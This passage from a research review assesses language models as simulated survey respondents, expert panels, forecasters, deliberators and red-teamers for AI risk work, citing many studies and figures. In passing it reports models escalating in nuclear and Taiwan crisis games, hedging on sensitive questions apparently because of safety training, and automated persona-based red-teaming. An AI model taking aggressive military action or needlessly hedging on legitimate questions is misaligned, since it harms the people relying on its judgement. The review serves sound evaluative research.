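Thin personas are a second likely cause. As with the finance chiefs, guessing individual opinions from a few facts produces guesses that are too alike, whether or not a language model does the guessing. Ku and colleagues used a Taiwanese election survey of 1,206 people to predict each person's answers to 14 questions from their background and their answers to 28 other questions. A random forest trained on other respondents kept less of the real spread in answers than two of the three language models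 did. A simpler statistical method that used only demographic traits kept 38% of the spread.

The random forest was right 58% of the time and the best language model 52%, although the language model had no examples to learn from. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 47% of the time. The language model did fairly well, but the researchers had given it the whole population's breakdown of answers to each question, which a pollster asking a new question wouldn't have.

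The same study shows that a realistic spread of answers doesn't guarantee accuracy. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, two of the three language models gave answers that varied more than real people's. But the models matched a respondent's exact answer on the 11-point scale 23% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the random forest. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models hedge on such a sensitive subject.

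Stereotypes are a third cause. In Li, Li and Qiu's study, GPT-4's most common answer on abortion was that a woman should always be able to choose, when the personas included at most sex, race and education. When the personas also included religion, its most common answer became that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. Half of the real respondents chose the first answer and 23% chose the second. The religious details were accurate for the people in each group, but GPT-4 gave them far too much weight.

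### What happens when researchers try to fix it

Li, Li and Qiu suggest making simulated answers more varied by combining answers from small groups. To simulate women, an analyst would simulate women of every race, education level and religion, then weight the answers by each group's size. This made GPT-4's answers on abortion more varied, but the chance of matching a real woman's answer fell from about 0.50 to about 0.35, because GPT-4 applied the religious stereotypes to the detailed personas. The method had little effect on immigration, since nearly every small group gave the same answer.

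Another approach is to ask a model what percentage of a group would choose each answer. The best reply is then the true split, which removes the incentive to name only the majority view. But even perfect percentages would give only the right totals for each question. Kumagae and Kaneko's adjusted samples had those totals and still covered real people less well than the statistical model did.

Giving the model more information about each person has had mixed results. The largest test is *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), from Columbia Business School. According to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the team gave GPT-4.1 about 128,000 characters of information on each of 1,784 people, including their personality tests and financial decisions. The people and their simulated twins then answered 164 new questions.

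| Information about the person | Accuracy (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Full history | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| None | 0.734 |
| Random answers | 0.629 |

The full history barely improved accuracy. It raised the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones from 0.145 with demographic facts alone to 0.197, which is still very weak. In Kumagae and Kaneko's tests, by contrast, a longer record of each simulated respondent's earlier answers improved coverage for all six models on both surveys, though never enough to match the statistical model.

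The kind of history probably matters more than its length. The Columbia team's new questions covered subjects such as spreading fake news and applying for jobs, about which a personality test may reveal little. In the Taiwanese survey, for every question, the model was given the answer to at least one closely related question. The finance chiefs' earlier answers, which were so useful for predicting their optimism, were answers to the same question.

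Training on real survey answers hasn't solved the problem either. Verasight's fourth report says its second study ran into difficulties even after the firm fine-tuned the models on human responses. When Shi and Haupt trained a model on philosophers' answers, its answers became less varied.

Stronger models are less likely to invent people who couldn't exist, but they may also be less likely to simulate real but unusual people. In Kumagae and Kaneko's tests, a model's size made no consistent difference to coverage. Switching to the more advanced GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually improved it, as did letting GPT-5.4 nano reason before answering, but these changes also moved the simulated people closer to typical respondents.

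### From the public to experts

The scoring problem also applies to simulated expert panels. Suppose 15% of researchers in a field think an AI project is too dangerous to continue and 85% disagree. If a simulated panel reproduced this split, a randomly chosen member would agree with a randomly chosen researcher 74.5% of the time. If the panel had no worried members, they would agree 85% of the time. Choosing the panel with the higher score would therefore exclude the people with the strongest concerns.

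Simulated respondents whose opinions are too consistent would cause a similar problem. A simulation that places every opinion on a single scale from worried to relaxed would have trouble reproducing the views of people in Field's survey who seemed to think the risks of AI are real but exaggerated.

The findings on disadvantaged groups are harder to apply to AI experts. Models may misrepresent poor or less educated people partly because those people have published less about their opinions. AI safety researchers are also a minority, but they write often about their opinions, so a model has plenty of material to work from and might even overestimate how many researchers agree with them. InternetUA reports that the Columbia twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. AI experts are highly educated, but those who expect a catastrophe do not hold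 moderate views on AI risk.

Pollsters can also use census data to decide roughly how many women over 60 to include in a simulated sample. No such count exists for AI experts, and people disagree about who qualifies as one.

On logic puzzles and factual questions, the Columbia twins were more rational than the people they represented. That is an error in a public opinion survey, but it could be useful in an expert panel that estimates a quantity, which should avoid human mistakes if it can. The twins were also more willing than real people to accept hiring by algorithm and targeted advertising. That wouldn't matter much for an estimate of how many ransomware gangs exist, but it could mislead an analyst studying whether people would accept a new use of AI.

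## Forecasts that can be scored against outcomes

A panel that estimates a quantity has to be accurate, whether or not it resembles real experts. Forecasting tournaments can test accuracy because their questions eventually have answers. A live tournament asks about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have memorised the outcomes, as it could have in the tests of simulated professional forecasters and of benchmark-score predictions.

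### The Brier score

Most comparisons between people and models use the Brier score. If $f$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one question is $(f-o)^2$. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time guarantees a score of 0.25.

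Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance of an event is $p$, the expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2=p(1-p)+(f-p)^2$$

The first term on the right comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is zero only when $f=p$. Without the squaring, a forecaster who believed an event had a 70% chance would do best, on average, by answering 100%.

Squared probabilities are hard to interpret, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed a Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index is $(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}})\times100\%$. Perfect foresight scores 100%, and always answering 50% scores 50%.

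### Models against superforecasters

Language models were poor forecasters until recently. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in a 2023 study by Schoenegger and Park, GPT-4 did not significantly beat answering 50% to every question. A year later, Schoenegger and colleagues combined forecasts from twelve models and could not distinguish their accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people. Those models are now obsolete, and an ordinary crowd is easier to match than superforecasters. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions. They seemed to beat the human crowd but were well behind a group of expert forecasters.

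The main comparison with superforecasters is a continuing test that *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Superforecasters clearly beat the best model in the first results. They were still ahead in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

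In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) had reported parity earlier, but on questions that had already resolved, where a search can return articles written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the developers found such leaks in 1.65% of search results and that their live test covered only 64 questions.

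The superforecasters never competed directly with the 2026 systems. They answered ForecastBench's questions once, in July 2024, and the institute adjusts for the difficulty of later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. The institute warns that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

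*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a problem that matters more for risk estimates. On market questions, the people and most of the models could see a recent market price. In August 2026, submitting that price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, but 442 of the 527 entries tested did significantly worse than the price. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and only 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%.

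A good score on market questions is weak evidence that a model can estimate a risk from scratch. Latent quantities have no market price for a model to rely on, and the simulated economists also relied on earlier human forecasts. The 51.5 figure probably understates how well the best systems perform, because the baseline models lack those systems' research tools.

Metaculus runs a live test in which the bots can't see the human forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains the method. Ten professional forecasters answer about 100 questions, and Metaculus compares their combined forecast with that of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

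$$100\times\ln\frac{\text{probability the bots gave to the actual outcome}}{\text{probability the professionals gave to it}}$$

The table includes the latest results, from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bots' average score | Were the professionals significantly better? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
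| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 82% as much probability as the professionals did. A score of −0.3 means they typically gave it 99.7% as much. The 95% confidence interval in spring ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so the two teams may still differ in skill. In the summer, professionals also took the top four individual places.

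Bots have done better in an open contest, the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer cup and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with one of the competing companies, but the leaderboard is public. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best systems now seem about as good as the best human forecasters.

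AI forecasters are also much cheaper. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports that one system took five minutes and cost $8 to estimate the chance that the rate of colds will halve by 2040. It gave 7%, another company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody will know for many years whether these estimates were right.

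### Does a persona make a forecast more accurate?

Metaculus gave 65 of its own bots the same persona, a professional forecaster at a job interview. Their scores still varied widely with the base model and how long it reasoned. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with high reasoning effort and 4.6 with the standard setting. In all eight such pairs that Metaculus compared, the version that reasoned more scored higher.

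Because every bot had the same persona, this doesn't measure the persona's effect, but Metaculus says its other research found that prompts matter less with stronger models. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) suggests that a model's general ability may matter most. Personas also added little to the accuracy of the simulated professional forecasters. These results suggest that a persona changes the style of an answer more than its accuracy.

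A direct test would be to enter the same bot twice, once with an expert persona and once without. One season might not be enough, because the margin of error on a Metaculus bot's average score is about four points either way after almost 300 questions. Comparing the two versions question by question would reduce that margin, but a small benefit could still take several seasons to detect.

Adding more panellists can make a panel worse. In the summer tournament, the ten best bots scored −0.3 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. An analyst with a limited budget would probably do better choosing a few models with good records than writing dozens of personas.

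### Forecasts of AI progress

Superforecasters have been bad at predicting AI. A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity asked 169 superforecasters and specialists, among other things, how well AI would do on several tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
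|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four surprises aren't independent, since the same rapid progress caused all of them. Expecting little change is usually a good habit, and across the tournament's resolved questions, individual forecasters could not beat a rule that predicted no change. But the surprises show how that habit fails when a technology is changing quickly.

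Forecasting bots may have learned the same habit, and their instructions sometimes encourage it. Metaculus tells them in its prompt that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sensible for a tournament in which two thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolve "no", but it could be bad for a simulated panel on AI risk.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In November, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with the company's model Claude.

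*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, had included a question about the same kind of breakthrough. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the problems by 2040. That forecast was reasonable, although the announcement came 14 years before the deadline. The 5% forecast looks worse, but about one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen.

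The more serious concern is that people's and models' forecasts were both too low. If they share a bias, adding a simulated panel to a human one won't correct it. The bias doesn't affect every question, though. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters' combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue.

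In an early comparison of models' and experts' forecasts of AI, *AI Predicts AGI* (Davide, Torre and colleagues, 2024) asked 16 models in December 2024 for the chance of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks) by late 2030. The answers ranged from 3% to 47.6%, with a median of 12.5%. The paper called this closely aligned with the 10% chance by 2027 in the survey by Grace and colleagues, but that agreement proves little because the dates were three years apart and the definitions differed.

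They also looked for ways to weight the models so that the combined forecast would be closer to the experts'. That makes sense for simulating expert opinion, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate if the experts are wrong.

A better comparison would give models and experts the same questions on the same day and score both later. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) makes a similar comparison for other events, publishing forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems side by side. The expert forecasts cover only six focal events, too few to rank the forecasters. The monthly expert panel on AI covers many more questions and could provide a much larger test.

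### The biosecurity experts and the virology test

A simulated panel that copied biosecurity experts perfectly would have copied a large mistake about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

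Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. A simulation that predicted the right date would have reproduced the experts' views less accurately, but it would have been more useful for assessing the risk.

We would have to ask the experts again to know whether they now put the risk at 1.5%. Those who thought the test was years away from being solved may have misjudged what solving it would mean. After learning how soon a model had passed, some might worry more about the speed of AI progress, and others might decide that the test was a poor measure of the ability to cause an epidemic.

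The same experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They put the chance of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. These figures are useful to policymakers, but only the experts' predicted dates have been checked against what happened.

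### Why a good record doesn't settle a rare risk

Suppose the true chance of some kind of disaster is 1%. One forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%. The second understates the danger tenfold, but the expected difference between their Brier scores is tiny:

$$(0.001-0.01)^2=0.000081$$

Luck matters much more. When a disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster who said 0.1% scores better by 0.000099. When one does, that forecaster scores worse by about 0.0179. The difference between their scores therefore has a standard deviation of

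$$0.018\times\sqrt{0.01\times0.99}\approx0.0018$$

on each question. For the expected gap to equal two standard errors, the number of questions, $n$, has to be

$$n=\left(\frac{2\times0.0018}{0.000081}\right)^2\approx2{,}000$$

That is about 2,000 independent questions, around 20 of which would end in disaster. Even then, the result would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. A logarithmic score, like the one Metaculus uses, penalises near-certain forecasts more heavily when they are wrong, but using it would still take nearly 1,100 questions.

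Forecasters who understate the risk of a disaster appear more accurate until it happens. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year, which takes 50 years on average to arrive. Until then, people who say almost 0% appear more accurate than those who correctly say 2%.

This is a problem for any panel that gives more weight to members with better records. If a simulated panel on AI risk weighted its members by their scores on rare events, the most worried members could lose influence year after year without being wrong. If the event they warned about were human extinction, their influence could not be restored afterwards, because nobody would be left to do it.

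The disagreements can be small in percentage points and still matter. Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. If 2.2% were right, showing that by the same method would take about 2,400 independent questions with the same two forecasts.

A forecaster's record on ordinary questions doesn't seem to help much either. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved barely correlated with people's estimates of existential risk. This is only moderate evidence, because 38 questions are a small sample and the groups were nearly equal in accuracy. Still, it doesn't support the idea that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk must be right because of their records.

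### Short-run and conditional questions

Forecasters can be tested sooner on more common events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as smaller AI accidents or successful attacks. By the same calculation, if the true chance is 20%, it takes about 256 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster who says 20% from one who says 10%. An organiser could collect that many in a few years. But a panel that is good at predicting small accidents may still be wrong about how often they turn into disasters.

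Conditional questions come closer to what a risk model needs. SaferAI, for example, prompts for estimates of how often criminals would succeed if an AI system could solve a particular task. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind top superforecasters. The good results on ForecastBench and Metaculus may therefore not carry over to estimates of uplift.

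A conditional forecast can be scored only if the condition comes true, and even then it may not show that the condition causes the outcome. Suppose experts think an epidemic is more likely if AI passes a virology test next year. They may think the test measures a dangerous skill, or they may see an early pass as a sign that AI is generally improving quickly. In the second case, stopping models from passing the test would do little to reduce the risk.

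The institute is trying to study this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can measure the decision's effect and compare it with a model's forecast. A game is much simpler than the real world, but it lets researchers see what would have happened otherwise, which history doesn't.

Conditional questions can also show which evidence people with different views would accept. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI development. The experts' median estimate was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%, on the condition that AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Both groups said that AI beating people at day-long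 tasks would give them little new information, since many already expected it by 2027. A simulated panel could cheaply test hundreds of such conditions and suggest which ones to put to the human experts.

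## Simulated experts in policy deliberation, crisis games and red-teaming

In forecasting tournaments, panels are scored on their numerical forecasts. But governments and companies also bring people together to debate a policy, rehearse a crisis or list what could go wrong with a new product. These meetings produce arguments, decisions and warnings, so a simulation could match the participants' average opinion and still be useless. It would also have to raise the arguments real participants raise, and its members would have to change their minds for similar reasons.

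### A nuclear debate rerun with simulated citizens

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 nuclear reactors. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey members of the public, give them information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, reran the poll with six language models. For each model, they created 498 simulated citizens, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party affiliation of a person who had answered the first survey. The simulated citizens read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six for three rounds.

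The table shows what share of those who took a side favoured resuming construction, in the real panel and in two of the simulated panels.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

All six simulated panels ended with a majority against the reactors, with support for resuming construction between 31% and 49%. The real panel had recommended resuming, so a government that relied on any of the simulations would have expected the wrong verdict. Yet when the researchers asked the models directly what the real panel had recommended, all six answered correctly.

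The simulated debate was much less extensive than the real session, which lasted three days and included expert presentations, questions and moderators. The real panel's stable share may also hide many individual changes of mind, because it excludes anyone undecided and the researchers had no individual records from the later surveys. So the study shows that the simulations got the verdict wrong, but not that they overstated how often people change their minds.

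Jang and colleagues tested whether the agents were persuading one another by repeating the exercise with each agent seeing only its own earlier statements. Final support for resuming was within 9 points of its level after the debates. In separate debates on environmental and family policy, 35 to 50% of agents switched sides. But for five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same when agents couldn't read each other's arguments. On six of seven questions, the side a group started on also made little difference. The groups moved towards the position that most of the personas had chosen in a private survey beforehand, as one would expect if the base model's leanings were causing the changes.

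In another test, the researchers gave each agent an argument against its position and varied the argument's stated source. For every model, fewer agents switched sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source. When the prompt presented the argument as the agent's own previous statement, 81 to 93% switched. The agents seem to have been continuing the transcript more than weighing the argument.

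None of this is visible in the debates. Two other language models rated them as respectful and increasingly responsive to what others had written. Groups in which nobody changed position scored at least as high as the other groups on almost every measure, so a thoughtful transcript is poor evidence that anyone was persuaded.

The agents did produce plenty of arguments, nearly doubling their number of distinct reasons during a debate, and most gave reasons for both sides. Jang and colleagues think simulated deliberation may be more useful for bringing arguments to people's attention than for predicting what the public would decide. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) similarly argues for rehearsing a debate cheaply before inviting real participants. But Jang and colleagues had no record of the Korean citizens' arguments, so they couldn't check how many of those the agents had found, or whether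 the agents had missed the dissenters' best ones.

Political parties have begun to consider simulated focus groups. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team has written guidelines for such groups. Novelli would let parties use them for internal brainstorming, where a mistake is easy to reverse, but not for deciding whether to join an alliance or learning how voters make sense of politics. One reason is that simulations tend to miss outliers, who sometimes change everyone else's mind.

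### How mediation can produce a false consensus

Suppose six advisers are discussing a licensing law for the most advanced AI systems. Three want to ban training until developers can prove that a system is safe, and three want voluntary standards. A mediator proposes the sentence "Oversight should be proportionate to the risk", and all six accept it. The report then records unanimous support for a sentence that doesn't settle whether safety requirements should be mandatory or voluntary.

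Repeated summaries can also lose an objection altogether. If each summary has a 70% chance of including a minority's objection, the objection has a 34% chance ($0.7^3$) of surviving three summaries. Participants who no longer see the objection may assume that someone has answered it. A summary that calls a view unusual can make a simulated expert drop it, as happened on one of Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware panels.

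Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, saw signs of this when simulated stakeholders, such as parents, regulators and product managers, passed on ideas about the risks of companion chatbots. One network copied a company's reporting lines, and another had close-knit clusters with a few links between them. On a five-point scale, ideas from the company hierarchy scored 2.95 for novelty and those from the clusters 3.18. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the simulated middle managers smoothed over end users' more radical warnings before these reached the top. Human managers may well do the same. The difference in scores is small, though, and the researchers didn't test their explanation directly.

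A model can also mediate between real people, as in Tessler and colleagues' 2024 work on helping groups find common ground. The participants hold their own opinions and can object that a draft misrepresents them or refuse to support it. In a fully simulated panel, one base model may write the opinions, the summary and the replies approving the summary. Good results from mediation therefore don't show that a model can replace the people.

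### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

The most detailed comparison of group decisions by simulated and human experts comes from a crisis game. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia formed 48 teams. They played advisers to the US president during a confrontation between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats.

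In the first of the game's two moves, the teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. In the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to respond to a China that either escalated or tried to preserve the status quo. The teams had 21 possible actions over the two moves, from diplomacy to military strikes, and there was no correct answer.

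GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game, with 80 simulated teams for each setup. The table shows how many of the 21 actions each model chose about as often as the experts did. It also shows how often teams that were cautious in the first move became aggressive in the second.

| Players | Actions matching the experts | Aggressive after a cautious first move |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 65% |
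| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 86% |

A "match" here means only that the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the margin of error for an action that half the teams choose is

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{48}+\frac{0.25}{80}}\approx0.18$$

The simulated teams could therefore choose an action 15 percentage points more or less often than the experts and still count as matching them.

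The models were more cautious than the experts on some choices and more aggressive on others. In the first move, all three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets. In the second, all three were more inclined to increase domestic weapons production. GPT-3.5 was the most willing of the three to fire on the Chinese boats, and it became more willing when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis. The first priority was to protect American lives, and the model may have given that more weight than avoiding escalation.

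The discussions were much less realistic than the decisions. The simulated advisers made short statements, hardly responded to one another and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the advisers had to reach agreement through discussion didn't help. One likely reason is that a single model wrote the whole conversation, so no adviser had information or goals that the others lacked.

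The decisions also did not differ significantly by persona when the researchers described everyone on some teams as strict pacifists and everyone on others as aggressive sociopaths. If current models behaved the same way, adding a cautious safety researcher to a simulated crisis team would add cautious statements to the transcript but not change the decision.

The amount of discussion did affect the models' choices. They chose more aggressive actions when they wrote a conversation before deciding than when they decided straight away. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression, but it also made all three models choose too many actions. An analyst could therefore change the models' advice just by asking for a longer discussion.

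These models are now old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable ones to hold better discussions. Newer crisis games mostly have models play against each other, so they haven't established whether this is true. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crisis games, with options from surrender to a full nuclear launch. In an earlier experiment, described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), models played eight countries over a 14-day crisis, and every model escalated, in no predictable pattern. Such games can show what might happen if governments let models make decisions. To learn whether a simulated team resembles human advisers, someone would have to repeat Lamparth and colleagues' comparison using current models, preferably with a separate agent for each adviser.

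### Finding what could go wrong

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults before someone else does. Hazard identification is the broader task of listing the harms a system might cause, including those that can happen without an attacker. Both matter to risk modelling because a harm that nobody lists is left out of the model, and Jackson and colleagues point out that a model covering only some of the possible scenarios may underestimate the total risk.

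One measure of a simulated list of risks is its coverage, the share of risks identified by people that it also includes. Zhou and colleagues collected 244 risks of companion chatbots from workshops with 45 AI practitioners, and 108 of them (44%) matched at least one risk from the simulations. This count combines matches from several different systems, including a single model acting as an expert, so any one simulation may have covered less.

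But 44% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the risks a second group of practitioners would have found, because brainstorming groups rarely produce the same list twice. The study also had outside experts rate only the risks that matched a practitioner's, so they never judged whether the simulations' other ideas were real discoveries or padding.

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, had experts rate ideas from both AI agents and people. The four products studied were a companion chatbot, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app for arranging assisted dying. Six agents, each with a one-word attitude such as "alarmed" or "enthusiastic", worked out the consequences of each product, then the consequences of those consequences. Thirty runs produced 27 to 47 distinct risks per product. Forty-two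 experts and 42 members of the public produced 13 to 33 in a similar exercise, even though some of them had AI help.

The human experts' list had fewer risks than the simulated one, and they were less systemic (less likely to spread through society), but the raters thought them more likely to happen. Members of the public raised more emotional concerns. Different experts rated the simulated and human lists, so some of the difference in ratings may come from how strict the raters were. Still, the simulated list seems better for finding remote possibilities, and the experts' list seems better for deciding what to deal with this year.

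Seven senior specialists then reviewed 85 of the simulated risks and added 19 new ones. Running the agents more often probably wouldn't have uncovered many of these, because the number of distinct risks levelled off after about 20 runs. Switching base models might not have helped either, since all three models the team tried produced mostly social consequences and almost no environmental ones.

Specialised subjects may be harder still. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 people for *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. AI assistance improved the teams' assessments of a companion chatbot but made little difference for a system that allocates donor kidneys. The model may have had less public writing on kidney allocation to draw on, as with ransomware gangs. The same problem could affect a simulated panel asked to list the ways AI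 could help someone misuse biology, since much of the relevant knowledge is also specialised.

The usual measures of red-teaming don't compare models with human specialists. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) found that adding personas to automated red-teaming made it succeed more often than other automated methods while keeping the attempts varied. A high success rate shows that the method finds faults, but not whether a specialist would have found the same faults or thought them important.

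Human red teams are an uneven standard for judging simulated ones. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no agreed scope or criteria and that most red-teamers employed by AI companies have limited knowledge of law, ethics or the social side of language. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) adds that focusing on attackers tends to draw attention away from harms such as racial stereotypes or poor treatment of dialects. These harms can happen in ordinary use, without an attacker. A simulated team that perfectly imitated a human one would probably miss them too.

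### Rating severity, and harms to small groups

Models can predict the public's average rating of how severe a harm is. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) had 109 Americans rate short stories about political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism caused by AI. Ratings from OpenAI's o3-mini correlated with the average human rating at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. The raters were members of the public, so this doesn't show that a model would agree with specialists.

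Individual raters hardly agreed with one another. On a larger set of stories, the reliability score between raters averaged only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A crowd's average can be fairly stable even so. If two people's ratings have a correlation of $r$, the averages of two separate groups of $k$ people have a correlation of

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Each test story had about 36 raters, so with $r=0.07$ the formula gives 0.73. A model can therefore match the crowd's average well but be almost no help in predicting what any one rater thinks.

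Barnett and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups, and the model didn't match any group better than another. That is reassuring, but the test was small. About 13 participants were Black, and each participant read a third of the stories, so each story had only four or five Black raters. The three harms also affect most people, and the result might be different for a harm that falls mainly on one group.

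An accurate average can hide a severe harm to a small group. Suppose an emergency phone line uses AI that can't understand a dialect spoken by 5% of callers. Those callers rate the problem 5 out of 5 for severity, and everyone else rates it 1. The average is 1.2, so the problem ranks below a nuisance that everyone rates 2.

Asking a model to rate each group's concerns separately would help only if the model represented the groups accurately. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 invented small group differences even for claims like "A circle is round". It warns that if a model understates one group's concern, fact-checkers could neglect the topics that affect that group most. As in simulated surveys of the public, the errors may be largest for disadvantaged groups, and a company's own staff may also be least likely to notice those groups' problems.

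*Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to predict how different stakeholders would judge the risks of medical AI, self-driving cars and fraud detection, then displays where the predicted judgements conflict. This could help an organiser decide whom to invite, but the predictions remain guesses until some actual stakeholders, such as patients or drivers, have confirmed them.

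Two studies suggest that simulated lists can also widen people's thinking. *Farsight* (2024) found that AI-generated harms and stakeholders helped some developers think beyond their own experience. Zhou and colleagues gave six teams of young chatbot users a simulated list of risks and five teams a list from practitioners, then asked all of them to think of more. The teams with the simulated list named an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for the others. All of the difference was in indirect consequences, and the teams with the practitioners' list named slightly more risks to privacy and security. The study counted ideas but didn't measure their quality, so some of the extra ones may not be useful.

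### Questioning the panel and holding it to account

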